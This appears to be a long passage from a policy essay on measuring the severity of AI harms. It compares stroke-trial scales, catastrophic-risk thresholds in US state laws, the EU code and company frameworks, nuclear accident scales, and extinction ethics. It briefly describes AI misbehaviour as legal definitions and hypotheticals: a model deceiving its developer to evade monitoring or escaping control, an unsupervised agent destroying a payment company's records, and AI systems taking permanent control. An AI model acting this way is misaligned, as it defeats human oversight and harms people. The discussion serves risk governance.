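In this expert's view, the future with mitigations is milder whatever values the levels have, as long as the values increase with severity. The size of the improvement depends on those values, so an official deciding whether the mitigations are worth their cost has to choose them.

### How stroke trials handle ordered outcomes

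Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure how well patients recover. Stroke trials commonly use the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The last column shows a set of utility weights that researchers have developed for the scale, where 1 is the best outcome.

| Score | Patient's condition | Utility weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No symptoms | 1.00 |
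| 1 | Some symptoms, but no significant disability | 0.91 |
| 2 | Slight disability, but independent | 0.76 |
| 3 | Needs some help, but can walk unaided | 0.65 |
| 4 | Can't walk unaided | 0.33 |
| 5 | Bedridden and in need of constant care | 0 |
| 6 | Dead | 0 |

The simplest analysis counts the patients who score 2 or lower. This avoids averaging but ignores any change that doesn't cross that cutoff. A treatment that moved bedridden patients from 5 to 3 by allowing them to walk again would appear to have no effect. Counting only catastrophic outcomes on a harm scale has the same drawback, because preventing a disaster with 900,000 deaths would not change the count.

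A *shift analysis* uses the whole scale. It usually compares the odds that treated and untreated patients score at least k, for each cutoff k, and estimates a single odds ratio for all the cutoffs. The MR CLEAN trial (2015) used this method to test a procedure that removes the clot causing a stroke. Among its 500 patients, the procedure multiplied the odds of a better score by about 1.67.

The single odds ratio rests on the assumption that a treatment changes the odds by the same factor at every score. If that were exactly true, the better treatment would stochastically dominate the other, because it would lower the chance of reaching every bad score. Shift analysis is therefore a good summary when a treatment helps across the whole scale but can mislead when the probabilities cross. The odds of reaching level 4 are a ninth as high in future B as in future A, but the odds of reaching level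 5 rise from zero, so no single ratio describes both changes.

Another ordinal method draws random pairs of outcomes, one from each future, and counts how often each future has the milder outcome. B is milder in 45% of pairs, A is milder in 10%, and the rest are ties. This method also favours B, because it counts a war that kills 10 million people as just one lost comparison. An analyst can therefore avoid arithmetic on the level numbers and still ignore the size of a catastrophe.

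Utility weights address this by assigning each outcome a number for how much it matters. The DAWN trial (2018), which tested clot removal 6 to 24 hours after a stroke, multiplied the weights in the table by ten and averaged them. The average was 5.5 for patients who had the procedure and 3.4 for the others. A reader who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate the result.

The weights also show that the Rankin scale's steps are unequal. Moving from 4 to 3 is worth more than three times as much as moving from 1 to 0. But apart from the step between 5 and 6, which is worth nothing, the steps differ by less than a factor of four, so averaging the raw scores in a stroke trial often gives a similar answer to averaging the weights. On the assumed death tolls for the MIT scale, by contrast, the step from level 4 to level 5 is about a million times as large as the step from level 2 to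 level 3, so averaging raw levels can give a badly wrong answer for AI risks.

Weights for AI harms would also be harder to obtain than weights for health outcomes. Researchers can ask people with a disability about their quality of life, then count how many patients in a trial end up in each condition. Nobody has lived through a global authoritarian lock-in caused by AI, and the probabilities of AI harms come from expert opinion. An analyst could still publish several sets of weights and show which conclusions hold under all of them.

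People can disagree even about the order of the levels. The DESTINY II trial (2014) tested an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve pressure after a massive stroke in people over 60.

| Outcome after six months | Operation | No operation |
|---|---|---|
| Score 3 | 7% | 3% |
| Score 4 | 32% | 15% |
| Score 5 (bedridden) | 28% | 13% |
| Score 6 (dead) | 33% | 70% |

If death is the worst outcome, the operation dominates because it lowers the chance of death, of scoring at least 5 and of scoring at least 4. But some people would rather die than be bedridden and need constant care. For them, the operation more than doubles the chance of the worst outcome, and neither option dominates. Under the utility weights, death and being bedridden with constant care are equally bad.

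People could similarly dispute the MIT scale, which puts an authoritarian takeover at level 4 and a $100 billion loss at level 5. Those who consider the takeover worse would reject that order, so they might not see a future that dominates another on the scale as the milder one.

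## Severity thresholds in law and company policy

A severity threshold reduces an ordered scale to two classes, harms that trigger a duty and harms that don't. If a regulator requires reports for harms at level 4 or above on the MIT harm scale, an accident with 100 deaths triggers the same report as one with 900,000, and an accident with 99 deaths triggers none.

The appropriate severity threshold depends on the duty it triggers. A duty to report applies after harm has occurred, so severity alone can trigger it. A duty to assess a model applies beforehand, so the rule must also cover how likely the harm is. A duty to withhold a model requires someone to decide how much risk is too much. American state laws impose the first two duties and leave the third to developers' own policies.

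### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "catastrophic risk" in almost identical words. In the California text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to either of these:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
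- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The harm must be large enough, and the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in share prices doesn't count as lost property.

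The laws also exclude risks from information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion just because a rival's foundation model already gives the same answers.

Legislators in California and New York both halved the casualty threshold before finalizing their laws. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final figure is more than 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists 100 deaths for New York, but that figure is out of date. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the New York State Senate's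 bill text uses California's figure of more than 50. Both states kept the financial threshold at $1 billion, which suggests that nobody derived one threshold from the other.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |
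| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what developers have to plan for. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of each new frontier model. Illinois goes further by requiring independent safety audits of frontier models, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes annual from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as the first to require such audits.

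The three laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks, but none sets a level of catastrophic risk at which a developer must withhold a model. The laws also define severity much more precisely than likelihood, since they attach no number to "foreseeable and material". A model with a 1% chance of killing 60 people and a model with a 1% chance of killing 60 million could both pose a "catastrophic risk" under the same definition.

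### When one injury is enough

The duty to report depends on a different term, "critical safety incident", which has four forms. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion apply. Another is a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, where a single injury is enough. A third is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or bodily injury.

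The fourth form applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It requires no injury or loss. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count.

These definitions leave a large gap for stolen models. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and direct the model in bank frauds that cost $20 billion. Nobody is hurt, so the theft clause doesn't apply. The thieves supervise the model, so its conduct probably doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk either. The developer might not have to report the incident under any of the three laws.

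California's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition that counts theft of model weights if it leads to property loss. Gomez and colleagues cite that definition when they discuss SB 53's reporting rules, which makes the duty to report look broader than it is.

### Europe's deadlines

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" without specifying a number of deaths or a dollar amount. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, bases the deadline for the first report on the kind of harm.

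| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines make more sense as a measure of urgency than of severity. A developer has five times as long to report a death as to report a failed power grid. Regulators can't reverse a death, but they may be able to stop a grid failure from spreading to other grids. The five-day deadline also covers stolen weights that no one has used yet, so the bank thieves' developer would have to report the theft in Europe if it had signed the code.

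Under the code, signatories also have to divide each systemic risk into tiers. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, although they may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the current model has not reached. Each developer chooses where its tiers begin, so "tier 3" at one company may be much more dangerous than "tier 3" at another.

### What companies call severe

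The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards address many smaller harms.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. Its thresholds are much lower, covering risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. California's threshold also counts serious injuries. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document did not replace the old definition. If "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework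 means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, its thresholds are 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for money.

Other developers' definitions vary just as widely. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 and since rewritten, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. xAI's framework of August 2025 used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Meta's 2025 framework gave no figures and referred to devastating, large-scale and potentially irreversible harm to humanity. Without figures, Meta's definition can cover harms that nobody has priced, such as the loss of democracy, but outsiders would struggle to show that the company had misapplied it.

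### A $20 billion loss without deaths

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent built on a frontier model breaks into a payment company and destroys its records. The lost money and repairs total $20 billion, and nobody is hurt. This loss falls in the gap between levels 4 and 5 on the MIT scale and at level 3 of 6 on the HSL. The next table shows how the rules classify it.

| Rule | Above the threshold? | Reason or consequence |
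|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Report within 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | Yes | Report within 72 hours |
| EU code | Yes | Report within 5 days as a cybersecurity breach, or within 2 if it also disrupts critical infrastructure irreversibly |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | Less than hundreds of billions |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | No, going by its examples | Less than hundreds of billions |
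| xAI, 2025 framework | Yes, if it was a cyberterrorist attack on critical infrastructure | More than $1 billion |
| Meta, 2025 framework | Unclear | No figure |

The three state laws mostly concern particular kinds of conduct that cause very large losses, so how a loss happened matters more than its exact size. If an employee of the attacker had supervised the agent throughout, the $20 billion loss would probably fall outside the laws, because the oversight condition would not be met. It would also fall outside them if it were a fall in the company's share price, or if the agent had simply given terrible investment advice to millions of people. A theft of $1.1 billion by an unsupervised agent, however, would qualify.

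### The price of a death in each threshold

Dividing a threshold's money by its casualties gives the rate at which the rule exchanges one for the other.

| Threshold | Money ÷ casualties | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | $1 billion ÷ 50 | $20 million |
| Earlier draft of SB 53, and xAI | $1 billion ÷ 100 | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic in 2023 | Hundreds of billions ÷ thousands | About $100 million |

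The last rate is very rough. Depending on how one reads "hundreds" and "thousands", it could be anything from $10 million to $1 billion.

With a higher dollar rate per death, a financial loss must be larger to equal the same number of deaths. The HSL mostly uses $10 million per death, so a $20 billion loss counts the same as 2,000 deaths. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would cover 2,000 deaths but not a $20 billion loss. At OpenAI's implied rate of $100 million per death, that loss equals only 200 deaths, which is below the threshold. People who disagree about whether OpenAI should treat such a loss as severe may be disagreeing about this rate.

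The state laws also count a serious injury the same as a death. In its cost-benefit guidance, the US Department of Transportation values a serious injury at about a tenth of a death. By that measure, 50 serious injuries equal about five deaths, and the implied dollar value of a death rises to $200 million.

Legislators may not have meant to put a price on injuries when they set a lower bar for them than for financial losses. Injuries are often known within hours, while financial losses take months to add up, so the lower bar could bring earlier reports. But a company that uses the same figures to decide which risks deserve the most work does put that price on injuries, whether or not anyone chose it.

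### Why developers act on capabilities

Company policies mostly use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, because a developer can test that before deciding whether to release the model. The developer can't observe in advance whether the model will lead to 50 casualties, how many people will misuse it, or how well their victims will defend themselves.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets its tiers by what a model can do. For biological and chemical weapons, tier 2 of 3 uses the same test as the Preparedness Framework's "high" level, which is meaningful help to novices. A model reaches tier 3 for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. Neither description mentions deaths or financial losses, although the definition of harm at the start of the document does.

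To get from a test result to a severity threshold, an assessor has to make several inferences:

1. The test score reflects what the model can do outside the test.
2. That ability would help real attackers do something they couldn't do with other tools.
3. Such attackers exist and would use this model.
4. They would get past the developer's safeguards and their victims' defences.
5. The attack would cause enough harm to cross the threshold.

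Testing provides evidence mainly for the first two, but the others matter just as much. For example, the right capability threshold depends on the number of attackers. Suppose a developer wants to keep the yearly chance that its model causes an attack with more than 50 casualties below 1 in 1,000. If ten groups attempt an attack each year, and one successful attack in 50 has that many casualties, the model must raise each group's chance of success by less than 0.5 percentage points. If 100 groups try, the limit is 0.05 points.

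The first inference is also uncertain. OpenAI says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score doesn't prove the model has it. It also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. These two statements are consistent only if a model has to score well below the danger point before the developer rules out the capability. OpenAI says that it applies safety margins, and that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

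Capability thresholds can understate or overstate the harm a model causes. A model in the lowest cyber tier could contribute to a $20 billion loss if enough criminals used it for ordinary fraud. If the developer gave access only to a few trusted security teams, a model in the top tier might cause no harm.

Severity thresholds can also leave out entire kinds of harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria a capability must meet before the Preparedness Framework treats it as relevant. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, so a severe harm that is hard to measure does not qualify. The Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, among its risks but has no tiers for it. OpenAI says monitoring after release may work better for manipulation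 than testing beforehand, which is reasonable, but it means no test result for manipulation can trigger a tier.

### The Berkeley proposals for intolerable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Under the commitments, companies can define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed how developers and governments could specify the thresholds in more detail.

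One of their main recommendations is a margin of safety. If experts think a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and that testing could understate its ability by 15 points, the developer should act at 45. They also recommend comparing each model with a suitable base case, to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one, and involving people outside the company in setting thresholds.

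Their first draft, in November 2024, covered intolerable misuse and defined it by capability. After workshops with outside experts, they added harms that can build up without any dangerous new ability, including large-scale discrimination and job losses. They argue that focusing on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities can distract developers from the harm current models do.

The broader scope makes it harder to decide whether a model has crossed a line. Raman and colleagues include "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" in their definition of intolerable risk, and people will disagree about which changes are unwelcome. They don't draw explicit red lines for intolerable outcomes, and they call for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". This is sensible advice for a developer that would otherwise wait years for better evidence. But somebody has to choose a number,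 or at least a test that a model can fail, before the threshold can stop a release.

### Testing the triggers on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues' study of ten incidents showed how pooling related cases can change the result. It also identified more general problems with triggers. For each incident, they worked out whether their own eight criteria would refer it to international coordination, at which step, and on what evidence. They then varied the facts to see when the answer changed. Five incidents qualified for referral, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither.

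Cumulative harm was one of the hardest cases. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. Each image on its own might be at severity level 2 or 3. California's law has no rule for adding them up, since it refers to harm from "a single incident". New York's and Illinois's laws copy the phrase and have no such rule either.

Some harms can't be divided into separate incidents and added up. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions" and give the example of roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. If such a condition always counts as an incident, the trigger is permanently on and officials will learn to ignore it, but if it never counts, they won't see the condition at all.

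Gomez and colleagues take their solution from banking, where firms monitor fraud losses and raise an alarm when these exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer might report when the share of users in crisis rises sharply or stays above its usual level for a month. This would detect a harmful product update quickly. It would be less useful for a harm that has always been common, because a steady rate becomes the baseline, however high it is. Gomez and colleagues also warn that developers will set their own baselines unless they first agree on definitions, and that there are still few recorded incidents to calculate a baseline from.

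Missing data makes even a clear definition hard to apply. A developer may see that its model helped someone with a weapon but not whether anyone was hurt, while a hospital may see the injuries without knowing that a model was involved. Neither can tell whether the incident has crossed a harm-based threshold. In one of the ten cases, Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but the case did not meet the criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

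For the gravest dangers, Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend a reporting trigger that doesn't depend on harm. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of any smallpox case, however few people are ill, and developers could similarly report any theft of model weights or any help their model gave with a weapon of mass destruction. Sharing data between companies would help with only some of the other gaps. For example, intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered a group of Russian influence campaigns included in the study, and the developers' own records would not have revealed the pattern.

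The study is better evidence of how triggers can fail than of how often they fail, because the researchers chose the ten incidents to cover different dangers. They also tested their own criteria, and other assessors might have judged some of the incidents differently. Their conclusions about California's law and the AI Act come from reading the texts, not from watching regulators apply them.

### Fixed numbers and the harms just below them

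Gomez and colleagues say California's figures give clear trigger points. A developer can plan around them, and a court can check whether at least 51 people were seriously injured without deciding what "serious harm to society" means. The EU's wording covers far more cases, but one company could read "serious harm to property" as a million euros of damage and another as a billion.

Harms just below the threshold aren't counted. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, but injures too few people and costs too little to qualify. The threshold also considers deaths and damage separately. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage doesn't qualify, although it is plainly worse than one with no deaths and $1.1 billion in damage, which does.

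A legislature could fix the second problem with the exchange rate that its law already implies. An incident would qualify if

casualties ÷ 50 + damage ÷ $1 billion > 1.

The incident with 40 deaths scores 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and would qualify. An incident with 20 deaths and $500 million in damage scores 0.9 and would not, so some serious harms would still fall below the threshold.

Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to underestimate losses. In California, where a loss of $1 billion triggers the duty to report, a developer that thinks a loss is between $700 million and $1.5 billion can wait for better figures, and the maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million. New York and Illinois leave less room for delay because the reporting period starts once the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

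A lower threshold would catch more harms but produce more reports, and officials might miss the important ones. A regulator can still go much lower than $1 billion, as the EU did in DORA, its rules on digital resilience for financial firms. According to a summary by Gomez and colleagues, DORA's thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and losses above €100,000.

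Regulators could also run two systems with different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that few systems in other industries succeed both in helping people learn from incidents and in holding companies responsible, because people are less willing to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. AI regulators could keep a mandatory report, backed by penalties, for losses above $1 billion and accept confidential reports of anything smaller, including near misses. The 40 deaths would still belong in the mandatory system, because a company might not report them voluntarily.

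## Catastrophe and extinction at the top of the scale

The top level of a harm scale, like a legal threshold, makes no distinction between harms above its minimum. Level 5 on the MIT scale begins at 1 million deaths and has no upper limit, so it covers everything from a very bad pandemic to the death of all 8 billion people alive.

This makes a probability of "catastrophe" hard to interpret. In the Delphi survey, most risks had at least a 10% chance of reaching level 5. A 10% chance would mean 100,000 expected deaths if every such catastrophe killed 1 million people, but 800 million if every one killed everybody. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that forecast covers the whole century, so it can't be used to divide a five-year forecast between extinction and smaller catastrophes.

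Even a tiny chance of extinction can account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose the 10% chance of level 5 consists of a 9.9% chance of a disaster that kills 1 million people and a 0.1% chance of extinction. The smaller disaster contributes 99,000 expected deaths and extinction contributes 8 million. A safeguard that halved the chance of the smaller disaster would cut the 10% to about 5%. A safeguard that ruled out extinction would cut it only to 9.9% but prevent about 160 times as many expected deaths.

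The HSL's top level, Level 6, is narrower. It begins at 500 million deaths, so the death tolls within it vary by a factor of 16 instead of 8,000. But it still applies the label "globally catastrophic" both to extinction and to a disaster that kills 500 million people and leaves 7.5 billion alive, about as many as there were in 2016. Wisakanto and colleagues leave the top open because, they argue, a rocket's failure has well-understood limits, while advanced AI could cause harm without any clear limit.

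### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The nuclear industry has already had trouble with a top level that covers too wide a range. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 1 to 7. Each level from 4 to 7 represents roughly ten times as much radioactive material released into the air as the level below. Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity.

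On 12 April 2011 the Japanese government raised its provisional rating of the Fukushima accident from level 5 to level 7, the same as Chernobyl. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) gives two estimates of Fukushima's release, 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, against 5.2 million for Chernobyl. Because the shared rating didn't show this difference, the ministry stated separately that Fukushima's release was about 10% of Chernobyl's.

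Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, proposed a replacement modelled on earthquake magnitudes:

M = log₁₀(20 × *R*),

where *R* is the release in terabecquerels, adjusted for how dangerous each substance is compared with iodine-131. The factor of 20 keeps the magnitudes close to the INES levels. The scale has decimals and no maximum, and one extra point means ten times the release.

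| Accident | INES level | Smythe's estimate of the release (terabecquerels) | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | 5.2 million | 8.0 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | 3.7 million | 7.9 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 7 | 1.6 million | 7.5 |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | 6 | 1 million | 7.3 |

The formula separates Chernobyl from Fukushima, but a magnitude is only as accurate as the estimate used to calculate it. The Japanese government's figures would put Fukushima between 6.9 and 7.1. Smythe's *Appendix* (2011) reports estimates of 6.2 to 7.6 for Kyshtym, a Soviet plutonium plant. The result for Three Mile Island is the most disputed. Official investigations concluded that the release was mostly xenon and krypton, which the body barely absorbs, with very little iodine. *Nuclear accidents*, Smythe's plain-language summary, gives the explanation that a large release needn't do much damage, and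 that American authorities suppressed evidence of the damage it did.

The size of a release is also different from the harm it does. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimated the cost of 174 nuclear accidents in dollars, counting each death as $6 million. By their estimates, Fukushima cost roughly five times as much as Chernobyl, although it released less. They found that costs rise by a factor of about 2.7 per INES level, and that Fukushima would have to be rated between 10 and 11 to fit the pattern.

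For AI disasters, the obvious counterpart to Smythe's scale is the logarithm of the death toll. A disaster that killed 1 million people would score 6.0 and extinction would score 9.9, so this measure separates the two ends of MIT's level 5. But a war that killed 99% of humanity would also score 9.9, which would be a defect if extinction is bad for reasons beyond the number of people it kills.

### Parfit's comparison

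The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Nearly everyone agrees that a war with survivors is worse than peace, and that extinction is worse still. Parfit expected most people to think that the larger gap was between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the gap between that war and extinction was much larger, because survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion more, so extinction could prevent nearly all of human history.

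How much worse extinction is than a war that kills 99% of people depends on whether future lives are counted. With 8 billion people alive, the war kills 7.92 billion and extinction kills another 80 million. Counting only deaths, the difference between peace and the war is 99 times as large as the difference between the war and extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated humanity's potential at 10¹⁶ or more future lives of normal length, which he considers conservative. If those lives count as much as present ones, the difference between the war and extinction is more than a million times as large as the difference between peace and the war.

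Parfit's ranking also assumes that the survivors recover. If there were a 10% chance that they never did, the expected loss from a war that killed 99% of people would include a tenth of the value of humanity's future. The gap between that war and extinction would still be larger than the gap between peace and that war, unless the chance of permanent collapse was above 50%. An assessor who accepts Parfit's argument therefore needs an estimate of the chance of recovery at least as much as an exact death toll.

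### What people say when asked

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to make a version of the comparison. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also changed the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% of people, to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which gap was larger. The table shows the share who found extinction "uniquely bad", meaning they chose the gap between 80% and 100%.

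| What participants read | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| A reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
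| A wonderful future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most people's first answer was the one Parfit predicted. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the victims and neglected the long term. The researchers designed the zebra and sterilisation versions to weaken the focus on immediate suffering. Both versions raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, although the rise for sterilisation in the US sample was not statistically significant (p = 0.059).

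The reminder about the long term is harder to interpret. It stated that humanity would have no future if everyone died, which is the main premise of Parfit's argument, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Even with it, about half of the British participants and most of the Americans weren't persuaded. The description of a wonderful future had a larger effect, which suggests people's judgments depend on how good they expect the future to be. The change from 99% to 80% could matter too, because it makes the last step, to extinction, a quarter as large in deaths as the step before it. In Parfit's version, the last step was only a ninety-ninth as large.

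Survey answers about extinction also depend on whether people first consider a smaller catastrophe. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. The comparison made people see extinction as a larger harm, though it had no detectable effect on how highly they ranked extinction against healthcare or education. A scale that puts both outcomes in a single "catastrophic" level removes that comparison.

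### Whether the unborn can lose anything

Many people think that extinction is bad mainly for those who die, because a person who never exists is not deprived of anything. The counterfactual definition of harm fits this view, since it requires someone who is worse off. If a couple decides not to have a third child, that child isn't worse off, and the same is true of a trillion such children. On this view, extinction would be worse than the 99% war because 80 million more people would die, and perhaps because the dying would know that nobody would continue what they cared about.

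The public is divided on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. American participants in a study by Schubert and colleagues gave an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. Participants in a study by Coleman and colleagues most strongly endorsed the loss of human progress, a duty to future generations and the pain of those dying as reasons for thinking extinction bad, so most people probably don't hold either view in its pure form.

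The main difficulty for the view is how it treats bad lives. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child who would live in constant agony, and that this wrong somehow concerns the child. But if future misery counts against survival and future happiness doesn't count in its favour, then every future generation is a reason against survival, and only the interests of people already alive can outweigh it. Antinatalists accept this implication. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) describes them as holding that choosing extinction is obligatory, even if the additional people would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off.

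This disagreement affects how a scale should be built. Someone who counts only the people now alive can measure severity by death toll, up to a maximum of 8 billion, and can reasonably put the 99% war and extinction in one level. Parfit's view rules out both choices, because it implies that these two outcomes differ more than any other pair on the scale.

### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

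In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom classifies harms on a grid rather than a single list of levels. The grid's two axes are scope (how many people and generations a harm reaches) and severity (how badly it affects each of them). A harm is "imperceptible" if people barely notice it, "endurable" if it is significant but doesn't ruin their lives, and "crushing" if it kills them or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. The invented AI examples below show how the grid works.

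| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A chatbot gives someone the wrong bus time | A scam takes someone's savings | A wrong drug dose kills a patient |
| Local | Traffic software delays a city by a minute | A city loses power for a week | Autonomous weapons wipe out a town |
| Global | Web searches get slightly worse | AI trading causes a world recession | An engineered pandemic kills 4 billion people |
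| Trans-generational (many generations) | A rare dialect disappears | Most historical records become unreliable | A world dictatorship lasts for 500 years |
| Pan-generational (nearly all future generations) | One minor painting is lost forever | Humanity never recovers a large part of its culture | Extinction, or a dictatorship that never ends |

Bostrom reserves the term "existential risk" for the bottom right cell. The grid separates extinction from a pandemic that kills half of humanity, while both scales put the two in their top level. It also puts permanent tyranny beside extinction, even if nobody is killed, because the ranking depends on how many generations' lives it ruins.

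The grid can rank harms only along its rows and columns. A worldwide recession is worse than one in a single country, and an attack that wipes out a town is worse than a power cut there. But the grid doesn't show whether a pandemic that kills 4 billion people is worse than the permanent loss of much of human culture. Its last cell is also open-ended. It would hold extinction, endless tyranny and any future worse than both, although Bostrom's chart marks room for a fourth degree of severity, "hellish".

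In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2018), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed a scale, inspired by the Torino scale for asteroids, that gives the public one rating for each danger. The rating is one of six colours, based mainly on how probable the danger is over the next century and adjusted for severity and other factors. They rated AI red, full-scale nuclear war and engineered organisms orange, natural pandemics yellow and asteroids green.

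Each colour corresponds to a level of preventive effort, which helps a government decide where to spend money. But the colours grade risk rather than severity, so they don't solve the problem of the top level. Turchin and Denkenberger rated both a large global food shortage and a full-scale nuclear war orange, and the colour alone doesn't show which is more likely or which could end civilisation.

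### Harms that leave people alive

A death toll misses some of the worst outcomes, such as a permanent loss of human control. AI systems could come to run the economy, the police and the army, and look after people well, without anyone ever being able to take the power back. On the first day, no one would have died or lost any money, but people could no longer correct later mistakes. If there were a 10% chance that the systems would eventually stop growing food and all 8 billion people would starve, the expected deaths would already be 800 million. An assessor who scored only realised harm would record nothing until it was too late to act.

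Ranking lasting tyranny against extinction means comparing a bad future with none. During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red than dead", meaning conquered by the Soviet Union or killed in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this comparison was too narrow because it ignored people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of nuclear war on future generations. If future generations count, the length of the tyranny matters a great deal. Those born after a dictatorship falls, even 50 years later, could live freely, but extinction would prevent them from existing at all. If the dictatorship never falls, the answer depends on whether life under it would still be worth living.

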